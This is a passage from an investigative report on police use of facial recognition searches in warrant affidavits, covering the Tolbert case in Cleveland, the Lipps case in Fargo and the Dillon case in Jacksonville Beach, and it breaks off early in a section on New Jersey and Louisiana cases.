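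Legg, who had been with the department for 29 years, acknowledged that he had received the search results, the disclaimer and multiple images. He also testified that detectives had compared the stills from the store with other pictures of Tolbert to verify that they showed the same man. That was more checking than Bussa's lineup had provided in Detroit, but it was still a judgment about how alike two faces looked, made by people who already had a name in mind. The affidavit does not mention the comparison, and it cites training in homicide investigation but none in face search.

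In Ohio, reckless disregard means that the officer had serious doubts about what he was swearing to. This is hard to prove against a detective who believes he has found the right man. The ACLU lawyers say Legg was at least reckless, because he had papers stating that the result was only a lead. But an officer can know that a lead needs checking, check it, and have no doubts left. Legg may have believed that Tolbert was the man in the store and still have known that the fusion center had not identified him. The judge would have to decide whether paragraph 20 was about who was in the store or about what the fusion center had found.

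The prosecutors said they would not use face search evidence at trial, so the court saw no need for a separate hearing on whether the technology was reliable enough for a jury. If the case goes to trial on those terms, the jury won't hear how the police got Tolbert's name. The only judge whose decision depended on the result had not known it came from a face search.

At the end of the hearing, the trial judge excluded everything police had found in the apartment. He compared the fusion center to an anonymous informant. Tolbert's lawyers had made the same comparison, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The judge said it "would throw up a red flag" if an affidavit disclosed that the source of the information admitted it was unreliable.

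The email had called Tolbert a likely match, and Legg had called him identified. The judge who corrected Legg overcorrected, treating the match as close to worthless. Clearview says in its disclaimer that its results need checking, but it does not admit that they are unreliable, and it says on its website that its algorithm did well in NIST's tests.

### A reversal that left the question open

On September 25, 2025, the Eighth District reversed the trial court's order. Some accounts treat the reversal as a victory for the police. *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, an online law review article, reports that the ruling made the evidence admissible and that the appeals judges thought there was probable cause without the face search.

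The article is correct that the appeals court did not find that Legg had lied, but the court did not find that he had told the truth either. Calabrese reversed because the trial judge had not determined whether Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough. The panel sent the case back for the trial judge to decide those questions.

The panel also wanted findings on a second legal test, from the Ohio Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *State v. Castagnola*. In that case, a suspect said he had looked up his victim's address in court records. A detective assumed he had done this online with a computer, rather than on his phone, and obtained a warrant for his computer without disclosing the assumption. Police found child pornography on the computer, and the court excluded the evidence.

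Officers may draw reasonable inferences in an affidavit, but the court held that they must disclose the facts behind any significant inference so that the judge can test it. An inference's significance depends on how relevant it was to the judge's decision and how complicated the reasoning was.

Paragraph 20 seems to fail on both counts. Police needed Tolbert's name to get to Apartment 1, but the affidavit omits the steps that led to the name. Someone had to choose the probe image, trust the software, pick one face out of several and judge that it was the man in the store.

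The court's response depends on Legg's state of mind. According to the ACLU lawyers, *Castagnola* requires a court to throw out the evidence if the officer hid the inference intentionally or with conscious indifference. If he was negligent, the court removes the inference, adds the facts he left out and reassesses the affidavit. That would be much better for the prosecutors, because an affidavit that properly described the search and included the parole address might be enough to justify the warrant. The lawyers insist that a judge who knew about the search "could not have approved the warrant", which seems overconfident.

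*State v. Archambault* (2024), a Minnesota case, concerned a television stolen from a clinic in Saint Paul. An analyst had reviewed 20 booking photos from a face search and passed on one man as possibly the thief. The judge found the technology and the process too unreliable to use as evidence, but he refused to dismiss the charge because the police had also received a separate tip identifying the same man. Legg's affidavit, by contrast, cites no separate source identifying Tolbert.

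After the Eighth District's ruling, the trial court excluded the evidence again and prosecutors appealed again. The ACLU and its allies filed a brief supporting Tolbert in April 2026. Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026), which draws on Cleveland.com's reporting, described the appeal as still undecided in June. In April 2025, Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* had presented the first appeal as a chance to decide whether police may use face search to get a warrant without telling the judge. No Ohio appeals court had decided that question in this case by the time of Hoodline's report.

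### 975 searches for 158 agencies

The sentence in Legg's affidavit matters more because searches like this one are not rare. News 5 Cleveland reports that Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, has a one-year, $60,000 contract with Clearview. In nearly six months, the county ran 975 searches through the fusion center for 158 police agencies, mostly in theft and fraud cases. These figures exclude searches that some suburban departments run for their neighbors.

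That is about six searches per agency, or roughly one a month. The searches were probably spread unevenly, but many of these agencies must have detectives who see a face search result only occasionally and have little chance to learn how often a "likely match" turns out to be someone else. The figures do not show how many of the 975 searches produced a name, or how many names ended up in a warrant.

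Officials refused to tell News 5 which agencies had asked for the searches, so a defense lawyer in the county can't use the figures to check whether a client's local police were among them. Fallon could challenge paragraph 20 only because the prosecutors gave him the Clearview report. The ACLU lawyers cite a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that police routinely failed to tell defendants they had used the technology.

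When News 5 asked Wayne Drummond, Cleveland's public safety director, whether the city used face search, he said "we're not using it right now". He may have meant that Cleveland has no software of its own, but its detectives could still send a photograph to the fusion center and get a name back, as they had in the Tolbert case.

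## Fargo: a neighboring department's search is taken for the state's

In Cleveland, Legg named the fusion center in his affidavit but left out the face search. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, mentioned the software in their court papers, but the detectives were mistaken about which pictures it had searched, and their chief at first misidentified the agency that ran it.

The lead pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee. On July 14, 2025, US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting a neighbor's children. She faced eight felony charges over bank thefts in Fargo, about 1,200 miles away in a state she says she had never visited. She spent 163 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after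 facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her time in the Tennessee jail was also related to unconnected probation violations, so Fargo's warrant may not account for all of that time.

Most of what is public about the search comes from two parties with a stake in the case. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained it at a news conference in March 2026. Lipps sued the city and its detective that September.

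### The face on the fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and a fake US Army ID card to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area. Zibolski later described an organized ring that trained people, almost all of them women, to draw money from home equity credit lines. They often kept the amounts under $10,000 to avoid federal reporting, according to KFGO (2026).

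Police in West Fargo, a separate city with its own department, were working on a similar case. They had used face search software since 2020 and allowed only two trained officers to run it, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. An investigator there used the software, Clearview, to search the photo on a fake ID that a suspect had used, and it returned a picture of Lipps from social media.

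West Fargo then gave the name to Fargo. News reports do not quote the message, but it was probably cautious. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* reports that Pete Nielsen, West Fargo's police chief, said the software had found a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". Carmenaty's (2026) *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* reports that even Lipps's lawyers say the results reached Fargo as a possible lead.

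Early reports instead attributed the search to Fargo police. Newswav's *Grandmother jailed for 6 months after AI error* said Fargo police ran images from the surveillance video themselves. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, which drew on charging documents from Lipps's lawyer, also said Fargo used software to identify her as the woman in the videos.

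The fake ID account is much better supported. Zibolski gave it on March 24, a week after defending the investigation, and it made his own detectives look worse. Lipps's lawyers, who dispute much else about the department's conduct, also say the picture came from a fake ID. The earlier version seems to have come from Fargo's own paperwork, so reporters who relied on the court file repeated a mistake already in it.

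A surveillance still shows the person at the bank counter, but the photo on a fake ID could be of the thief or a stranger, or it could be copied from the internet. Zibolski said that if he used a fake ID himself, the photo on it "doesn't necessarily mean that I am the person that's in that fake ID".

Clearview may have matched the face on the card correctly. If the forger copied a photo of Lipps from social media, she was the woman on the card and a victim of the scheme. The card might instead have shown someone who looked like her. The public accounts don't establish which, but in either case Fargo police could not have learned from the search who had walked into the bank.

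According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, Zibolski said his detectives had also assumed that the ID West Fargo searched was the one used in a Fargo incident on May 9. If it was not, the lead belonged to another city's case.

### What the detective compared

Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective on the case, compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and Tennessee driver's license photo, according to police records that WDAY, a local broadcaster, obtained and Reason summarized. Upworthy's later retelling lists the similarities as facial features, body type and hairstyle.

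Heck was right to go back to the video, because it showed the thief, but resemblance was a weak test of this lead. A forger has good reason to pick a photo that looks like the person who will hand over the card. Anyone who resembles the photo is then likely to look somewhat like the thief too, so a wrong lead could easily pass the comparison.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the lead had a 30 percent chance of being right, and that Heck would see a resemblance 95 percent of the time if Lipps was the thief and 60 percent of the time if she was only a lookalike. Seeing a resemblance would then raise the chance that the lead was right to about 40 percent.

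Her bank records were a far better test, because if she was shopping in Tennessee, she could not have been at a bank counter in Fargo. Heck already knew from her driver's license where she lived. Her lawyers say that nobody checked whether she had traveled to North Dakota, that no bank witness had picked her out, and that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the video. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represented Robert Williams, says in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that police also had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA.

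Zibolski insisted in mid-March that the software was not the only basis for the case. He declined to describe the other steps because the investigation was still open, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. One of those steps was Heck's comparison of the photos. The department has had a strong incentive to describe any stronger evidence.

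Fargo police sent the case to the Cass County State's Attorney on June 2. According to the department's timeline, published by Coen (2026) in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, prosecutors issued charges on July 1, and a judge signed the warrant and authorized extradition the same day.

Lipps's lawyers allege that, in his statement to the judge, Heck presented the match as a positive identification and did not disclose that it came from a photo on a fake ID. The city and Heck deny that he presented her as positively identified or misrepresented the results. FOX 9's description of the charging documents supports the lawyers' claim about the photo, since it connects the software's result to the surveillance video. The description doesn't show whether Heck warned that the result was only a lead.

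If that description is accurate, this judge knew more than the one in Cleveland, who did not know that police had used a face search. Yet even a judge who understood the software's limits would have been misled. The obvious question is whether the software confused the thief with someone else, but the picture might not have shown the thief at all.

City officials treated the warrant as evidence that the case had been sound. Zibolski said that the State's Attorney had reviewed the investigation and that a judge had then found probable cause. Mayor Tim Mahoney made the same argument about the judge in a statement reported by KFGO. The approval of the State's Attorney and the judge shows that the case looked adequate on paper, but if both relied on Fargo's description of the search, neither could have noticed that it named the wrong picture.

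### Who ran the search

When reporters began asking about Lipps in March 2026, Zibolski described the search as "an AI function through the North Dakota State Intelligence Center", according to FindLaw. That agency is the state's fusion center, and its full name is the North Dakota State and Local Intelligence Center. On March 17, he was still assuring the public that the process had "a number of checks and balances", Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) reported.

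Two days later he learned that West Fargo had run the search on its own system. He told the news conference that neither he nor anyone else at his executive level had known West Fargo had one, and that if they had, the department would certainly not have allowed it to be part of the investigation.

He explained the detectives' mistake slightly differently. He said West Fargo had forwarded the lead, and his detectives "assumed, wrongly" that it had also sent in the surveillance photos along with the photo ID. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* reports that they thought West Fargo had submitted those photos to the state's system. On this account, the detectives knew the ID was part of the search and believed the software had also checked the thief's own face.

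Someone in Fargo's department probably knew about West Fargo's software. West Fargo says it gave Fargo the lead at Fargo's request, and Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo had received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use its equipment. Fargo's detectives may have thought that West Fargo passed such requests on to the state, but the software was not a secret. Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology, records that the city paid Clearview $1,000 in 2020. Fargo's leaders could have learned about the software by asking West Fargo or their own detectives.

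Confusion about the source can also make one lead look like two. *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (Gall, 2026), which summarizes WDAY's first reporting, attributed the match to Fargo and added that Lipps "also came up" when West Fargo used the software on a similar case. Two departments identifying the same woman independently would be much stronger evidence than one department's result appearing in two files. Fargo's records listed her as the prime suspect in four of seven cases in the area, which may have made the evidence look broader than it was.

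According to Carmenaty, the lawsuit alleges that Heck received results from both a West Fargo analyst and the state center. Zibolski said only that the surveillance photos had not gone to the center, so the center might have run its own search of the fake ID or just passed along West Fargo's result. Unless evidence of a separate state search emerges, it is safer to count one search.

Fargo sent the state center all its surveillance photos in March 2026, about ten months after the thefts. Zibolski then said the department had more work to do on Lipps and on "some of these other folks who have come to our attention" because of those photos. *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, says more explicitly that the center's analysts returned other possible suspects.

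Neither account reports how many names there were or whether Lipps was among them. Her absence would count in her favor, though it would mean little if the center's gallery had no photo of her. The new names are only leads, but a search of the right pictures produced other people to investigate, and Fargo could have had those names before it asked for a warrant.

### The same name in West Fargo

West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but did not seek charges against Lipps. Their department told MPR News that it did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in its city (*Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*). The detectives had not cleared her, and her name remained an unconfirmed lead. The reports don't mention West Fargo checking her bank records or having evidence that she was in Tennessee.

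| | West Fargo | Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Picture searched | Knew it was the photo on a fake ID, having run the search | Assumed that the surveillance photos had gone in too |
| Software | Its own Clearview account | Chief first credited the state center |
| Rules at the time | Trained users only, and no arrest on a match alone | No written policy and no in-house training |
| Cases | One incident in the city | Several thefts |
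| Decision | No charges | Sought charges, which became eight felony counts |

West Fargo's rule against arresting on a match alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a ban on relying "solely" on a match is easy to satisfy with a weak second step. Heck could have argued that he met such a rule because he had compared Lipps's photos with the video. Bussa could have said much the same about his lineup in Detroit.

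It probably mattered more that West Fargo knew what it had searched. An investigator who has just put the photo from a fake ID into Clearview is less likely to think that the software has recognized a woman on a bank video. The department also seems to have had modest expectations of the tool. The lawsuit quotes a West Fargo captain who called it "close to a last-ditch effort", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, which took the quotation from a Fox News report on the complaint.

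But Fargo may have had more evidence, or more pressure to solve several thefts. Two departments and one lead are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Nielsen said that when his department sends out such information, it is the receiving agency's job to decide whether it justifies charges. That is reasonable if the receiving agency gets the information it needs to decide. West Fargo knew that the picture came from an ID card and that its own detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo misunderstood the first fact, and no account of the case reports that West Fargo told it the second. One more sentence in the message stating which picture West Fargo had searched, and which ones it had not, might have prevented the mistake.

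### What Fargo admitted and what it changed

At the March 24 news conference, Zibolski said his department had made "a few" errors and had overlooked steps before sending the case to prosecutors. He described it mainly as a training problem and said he had found no malicious or intentional conduct so far. He apologized to the community for the damage to its trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. He also said that West Fargo's system had "made that identification of Ms. Lipps", then corrected himself: "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect".

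By then he had issued a temporary directive, on March 20, barring detectives from using other departments' face search systems. "We don't know how it's run or how it's overseen", he said of West Fargo's system. Nielsen told KVRR that Fargo police had asked his department for help with the software within the previous week.

A permanent policy took effect on March 25, two days before Zibolski retired. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) allows officers to send pictures only to approved intelligence centers, such as the state center, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It prohibits them from using other police departments or private companies. Like Michigan's warning, it describes a result as an investigative lead, not a positive identification.

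Several of the department's rules respond directly to the Lipps case. Officers should submit all the probe images from an incident. They must record which agency ran the search, how many leads it produced, and what else they did to confirm a person's identity. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor has to review it with the investigator and confirm that independent evidence supports the lead. The commander in charge of investigations is also supposed to audit face searches monthly, including how the cases turned out. If the department carries out these audits, it could eventually learn how often its leads are right, which few agencies know.

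The ban on outside departments is the least convincing part. It would have kept this lead out of the file, and it makes the source of a result easier to trace. But West Fargo was the more careful of the two departments, and Nielsen says its software is similar to the state's. If the state center had searched the same fake ID with software that covers social media, the search could have returned the same woman, and Fargo could have made the same mistake about the picture.

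The policy also does not require officers to record which probe image produced a lead, which is where the Lipps lead went wrong. An officer could submit a fake ID and ten surveillance stills, get one name back and follow the rule without recording that only the ID had matched. Officers do not have to describe the search in an affidavit either. Detroit's settlement with Williams goes further by requiring examiners to tell courts what made a search less reliable.

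### The lawsuit and the city's answer

Lipps sued the city and Heck in federal court on September 15, 2026, for $10 million. She claims unlawful arrest, denial of due process, false imprisonment and malicious prosecution, and she blames the city for having no policy, training or supervision on face search.

Some of the allegations against Heck are easier to support than others. Fargo has effectively conceded that the match came from the ID photo, though not that Heck hid this from the judge. The complaint, as Carmenaty reports it, also alleges that he knew Lipps had never been to North Dakota. In March, her lawyers had said only that they had seen no sign that police checked whether she had been there. The complaint's allegation is more serious because, if true, it would mean Heck was dishonest in seeking the warrant, not just careless.

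The city and Heck filed their answer in November. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they admit that Fargo had no written policy or in-house training on face search. They deny that Heck failed to investigate further and that Fargo officers treat results as positive identifications. They stress that other agencies ran the searches, and argue that any fault belongs to Lipps or parties outside the city's control.

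The first argument is weak. West Fargo ran the search, but Fargo chose to ask for charges, and West Fargo's lead was hedged, as far as anyone has described it. The defendants' claim of qualified immunity, which protects officers from damages unless they violated clearly established law, is stronger. The errors Zibolski admitted do not by themselves amount to a constitutional violation, and Biometric Update gives the city a reasonable chance of winning. The admission about policy and training could still hurt the city, because in a federal civil rights case a city is liable only if its own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation.

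No court has decided whether Heck misled the judge, and the department has not cleared Lipps. Travis Stefonowicz, who became interim chief after Zibolski, told A&E that an internal review had found the investigation "could have been more complete" and that prosecutors might refile charges if further work supported them. According to Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, Lipps's lawyers asked for a specific statement that she had no part in the thefts and did not get one.

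The prosecutors had dismissed the charges without prejudice, so they can bring the case again. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on December 2 that the city had asked the court to dismiss her lawsuit with prejudice, which would prevent her from refiling it.

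## Jacksonville Beach: a score reported as a "93 percent match"

Unlike the judge in Cleveland, the judge who approved Robert Dillon's arrest knew that police had used face search. Scott O'Connell, an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, wrote in his affidavit that photos of the suspect had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon, a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A sheriff's deputy arrested him at home on August 26, 2024, on a charge of trying to lure a child. He spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case two months later. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*, his attorney had given them evidence that he was at work on the day of the alleged crime.

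Most public information about the search comes from two versions of the complaint that Dillon's lawyers filed in federal court. The first, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), is dated June 10. The ACLU's amended complaint replaced it on July 13. Both quote O'Connell's notes and his warrant application. But the lawyers make many of their claims about the search itself "upon information and belief", meaning they think the claims are true but cannot yet prove them.

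### A photograph of a screen

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage and took two cell phone pictures, apparently of the computer screen. They show the man's face at low resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

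O'Connell took over the case a week later. He looked through booking photos and the county's sex offender registry and found nobody. In late November he sent a bulletin to surrounding agencies asking whether anyone knew the man. The lawyers say he had the footage by then but sent the cell phone pictures. They also believe these pictures were too poor for a reliable search, citing federal forensic guidance that face search typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. They don't give a measurement for the pictures.

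O'Connell already had a better clue. Brenda Wilson, the restaurant's manager, had told him that the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times, which suggested that he lived or worked nearby. The man also seems to have ordered through an app or online, so McDonald's may have had his phone number or payment details. As far as the lawyers know, nobody asked for them.

### Who ran the search, and what came back

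James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, received the bulletin and emailed O'Connell on December 15. O'Connell wrote in his notes that Walters "advised the provided photos were submitted through a facial recognition program". It is unclear from this wording who submitted the photos or to which program.

In June the lawyers believed, and wrote, that Walters had put the pictures into the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES), which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office has run since 2001. It now holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's license photos, and 221 agencies can search it, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026).

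In July the lawyers dropped the Pinellas sheriff from the lawsuit and wrote only that Walters had used "an FRT database" (facial recognition technology). They also added a complaint that Jacksonville Beach had no rules for results from systems other than FACES. They did not explain why, but they had probably learned, or come to suspect, that Walters had used different software. Some earlier press accounts had also rested on inference. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025), for example, relied on a digital rights group's statement that the Jacksonville office uses FACES. So the search probably took place at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, but it is unclear which gallery was searched, and Pinellas may have had no part in it.

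The lawyers write that the software put Dillon on a list of possible matches, but they do not give the list's length or his rank. They believe that Walters did not give O'Connell this information, and they found no sign that O'Connell asked for it.

The 93 was presumably a similarity score, but its scale is unclear. If the search ran on FACES, the number is a little odd, because FACES uses Idemia algorithms, and the Idemia scores that Grother and NPL reported run into the thousands. Either the police version of the software or a person converted the score to a scale of 100, or the 93 came from another vendor's product.

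Nobody outside the two agencies can yet tell who first expressed the search result as a percentage. The earliest known text is O'Connell's note, which contains the claim that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers attribute the phrase to Walters, but neither complaint quotes his email. A 2026 case gives the lawyers some support. The Jacksonville sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man, over a stolen car, and its staff described his face search result as an "85% match". O'Connell had nothing to do with that case, so the percentages probably came from the sheriff's office or its software.

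### From likeness to likelihood

If the software did return a 93 on a scale of 100, the sentence in O'Connell's notes was close to accurate. The words "on facial features" limit it to a comparison of two pictures, but readers tend to skip that limit, as later accounts of the case show. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) called Dillon "a 93% match for a crime he did not commit." Reason wrote that the software had concluded "with 93 percent confidence" that he was the suspect. Biometric Update, a trade publication that covers this technology, went furthest, calling the figure a "match probability score" in *Daytona Beach approves police facial recognition searches of driver’s license photos*.

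All of these writers sympathized with Dillon or at least knew he had been cleared, yet they treated a measure of how alike two faces looked as a measure of how likely he was to be guilty. O'Connell, unlike them, had no warning that the number was wrong.

To see how far apart the two can be, suppose that one pair of strangers in 10 million scores 93 or more, and that the culprit's own photo, if the gallery has one, does so 80 percent of the time. These figures and the galleries below are invented. The larger gallery has 20 million people because many people in a collection like FACES have more than one photo.

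| Gallery | Chance the culprit is in it | Strangers expected to score 93 or more | Share of faces scoring 93 or more that are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One county's mugshots, 200,000 people | 50% | 0.02 | 95% |
| Statewide, 20 million people | 90% | 2 | 26% |
| Statewide, 20 million people | 10% | 2 | 4% |
| Statewide, 20 million people | 0% | 2 | 0% |

In the second row, 100 searches would turn up the culprit 72 times and strangers about 200 times, so 72 of 272 faces would be right. The third row might describe a thief from another state, who probably has no Florida license. The score is the same in every row. A score of 93 would mean a 93 percent chance of a correct match in the second row only if about one pair of strangers in 370 million could reach it.

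Even a perfect score would not show who committed the crime. In May 2025 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a supermarket assistant manager, whom The Florida Trib calls Nick, after someone sent photos of him to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Nick says investigators told him they had identified him with face search. They had correctly identified the man in the photos, but another man had taken the photos from the internet and sent them.

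### Why the number arrived and the warning did not

Florida agencies had several written warnings about face search results. Pinellas County's training materials call FACES "an investigative tool only". Jacksonville Beach had a written order, in force since April 2022, under which FACES results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers must make their own "identity determination". Daytona Beach's more recent agreement with the state's motor vehicle department describes results as leads, not a "positive comparison".

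All of these warnings are in manuals and contracts, which an officer reads once, if at all, while the 93 percent score was in the email about this suspect. If the lawyers are right, that email contained no warning for O'Connell to leave out.

A percentage is also easier to copy than a warning. A detective can drop "possible" from "possible match" and the sentence will still look complete, but there is less reason to drop the number because it is the most interesting part. O'Connell's line about the 93 percent match, from his December notes, appeared unchanged in the affidavit seven months later.

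The number can also take the place of a warning. A judge who reads "93% match" may think the officer has already disclosed the uncertainty, and that it is small, about 7 percent. If the officer had written only "match," the judge might have asked how good the match was.

Officers may also mention scores selectively without realizing it. In a 2015 drug case, according to the complaint, an analyst at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office sent detectives Willie Allen Lynch's photo and criminal history and named him as the likely culprit, although the software had given the match a low confidence rating. The detectives later conceded that they had not received the other candidates' photos. Lynch maintained that the match was wrong. In Dillon's case, the office passed on a name with a high score. Two cases don't establish a habit, but if analysts decide case by case whether to mention the score, they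 have more reason to mention a high one, and detectives will come to think that face search scores are nearly always high.

### What O'Connell told the judge

O'Connell phoned Dillon on the day the email arrived. Dillon recalls him saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance video and was "convinced it was you". Dillon told him he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell did not record the call in his file, the lawyers say, so the public account is Dillon's. If it is accurate, O'Connell had made up his mind within hours. The score may have persuaded him, or he may have looked at the two faces and thought they were the same.

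On January 10, 2024, another officer showed Wilson six photos, one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The lawyers object that she had not seen the man approach the girl, but that matters less than they suggest, because police needed to know who the man was and Wilson had seen him in person several times. That made her a better witness than the contractor in Detroit, who had only watched a video.

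Their other objection is stronger. The software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man on the footage, and police then chose the other five photos because they looked like Dillon. So he probably looked more like the man Wilson remembered than the other five did, whether or not he was that man. Her choice was some evidence against him, but much less than her certainty implied.

O'Connell also asked for license plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. The readers had recorded neither in the county between November 1 and November 3. This is only mild evidence in Dillon's favor, since cameras miss cars and a person can travel in someone else's. After January 19 the file has no entries until July 31, 2024, when O'Connell sent his warrant request to the State Attorney's Office. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

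| What O'Connell had | What he wrote in the warrant application |
|---|---|
| A "93% match on facial features" | The same words |
| Poor pictures of the man's face | No mention of their quality |
| His department's rule that results are "strictly investigative leads" | No mention of the rule |
| A manager who was busy and had missed much of what happened | A witness who gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
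| Her statement that the man was a regular | No mention |
| Dillon's home, more than 300 miles away | No mention of the distance |
| Two vehicles that the plate readers had not recorded | No mention |
| Dillon's denial and his scar, by Dillon's account | No mention |

O'Connell also wrote that Wilson had chosen "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". Earlier in the same document, he had written only that Dillon matched the photos. Here he described Walters as having identified Dillon, which makes Wilson's choice seem like independent confirmation. O'Connell was more open than Legg had been in Cleveland, since he disclosed the face search and named the officer who reported it. But the judge could not have learned from the application that the software had returned a list, or that nobody had told O'Connell how long it was.

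The worst omission was that the culprit was described as a "regular customer" but Dillon lived in Fort Myers. His address was good evidence that the lead was wrong, whereas in the Cleveland case, Tolbert's parole address was good evidence that the lead was right. Suppose that 5 percent of the restaurant's regulars live outside the Jacksonville area, compared with 90 percent of lookalikes drawn from the whole state. Dillon's address would then cut the chance that he was the culprit from 26 percent, the figure in the second row of the first table, to about 2 percent. Wilson's choice would raise that chance again, but a judge who had both facts would at least have asked how a man from Fort Myers came to be a regular.

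### What the agencies answered

The Jacksonville Beach police said that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office and that it is "solely their decision" whether to go ahead. But the prosecutors there had to rely on O'Connell's account of the evidence, as Fargo's prosecutors had relied on a detective's.

T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, told a local television station that if an officer brought him a face search hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". He is right that a hit is not probable cause. But his own office supplied the hit in this case and, if the lawyers are right, reported it as a percentage without a warning. His office also defended the Richardson arrest, saying that "the victim chose Mr. Richardson out of a photographic lineup", according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial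 Recognition*. Jacksonville Beach could offer a similar defense, although it was the restaurant's manager who picked Dillon, and police never showed the photos to the girl.

Pinellas County gave the fullest reply, in a statement to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026). It denied failing to train anyone, said that results "are never 'matches'", and blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer for finding probable cause "solely" from a photo in a list of results. This isn't quite fair to O'Connell, who also had Wilson's choice, however weak. The criticism applies better to whoever first wrote "93% match". The training materials also have a gap, because according to the lawyers they leave users to decide whether a result is a match without any procedure for doing so.

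In the amended lawsuit, Dillon accuses O'Connell and Walters of malicious prosecution and blames the city and Sheriff Waters for poor policies and training. He wants damages and new written rules on face search. The claim against Walters is unusual because he swore to nothing and did not ask for a warrant. Dillon's lawyers argue that Walters's description of the result was at least reckless and that the judge relied on it.

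Much will depend on what Walters wrote in the December 15 email. If he wrote only "93% match", he gave O'Connell a number that almost anyone would misread. If he included the usual warning or the other candidates, then O'Connell left them out, and the case against O'Connell is stronger. When the lawyers filed their July version, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

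## New Jersey and Louisiana: leads from outside agencies become warrants

O'Connell named the colleague who had sent him the face search result, so the judge in Florida at least knew what kind of result it was. Officers in two earlier cases were less open about leads from outside agencies. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, in 2019, two officers swore separate affidavits against Nijeer Parks based on the same face search, but only one mentioned it. In Louisiana in 2022, a Jefferson Parish detective attributed Randal Quran Reid's name to "a credible source". Baton Rouge police then got the name from Jefferson Parish and obtained their own warrant.

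Neither man had been near the crime he was accused of. Parks spent ten days in jail and Reid spent six. Both sued, and most of the available detail about their cases comes from their side. An ACLU brief supporting Parks quotes the affidavits, emails and testimony at length, and Reid's lawyers attached the warrant papers to his complaint.

### A photograph of a fake license

On January 26, 2019, Woodbridge police answered a shoplifting call at a Hampton Inn. The man they questioned gave them a fake Tennessee driver's license, then fled by car, hitting a concrete pillar and a police car and almost striking an officer. According to CNN (2021), two eyewitnesses told police that the photo on the license matched the man they had seen. The license photo was therefore a better probe image than the one in the Lipps case, which might not have shown the thief.

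The copy that reached the software was much worse than the license. An officer photographed the card at low resolution, and the photograph went into a flyer, which was emailed as a PDF. The person who ran the search then cut the face out of the flyer and resized it. The ACLU lawyers write that by then the image was blurry, with heavy shadow on the sides and bottom third of the face and a stray mark across the forehead.

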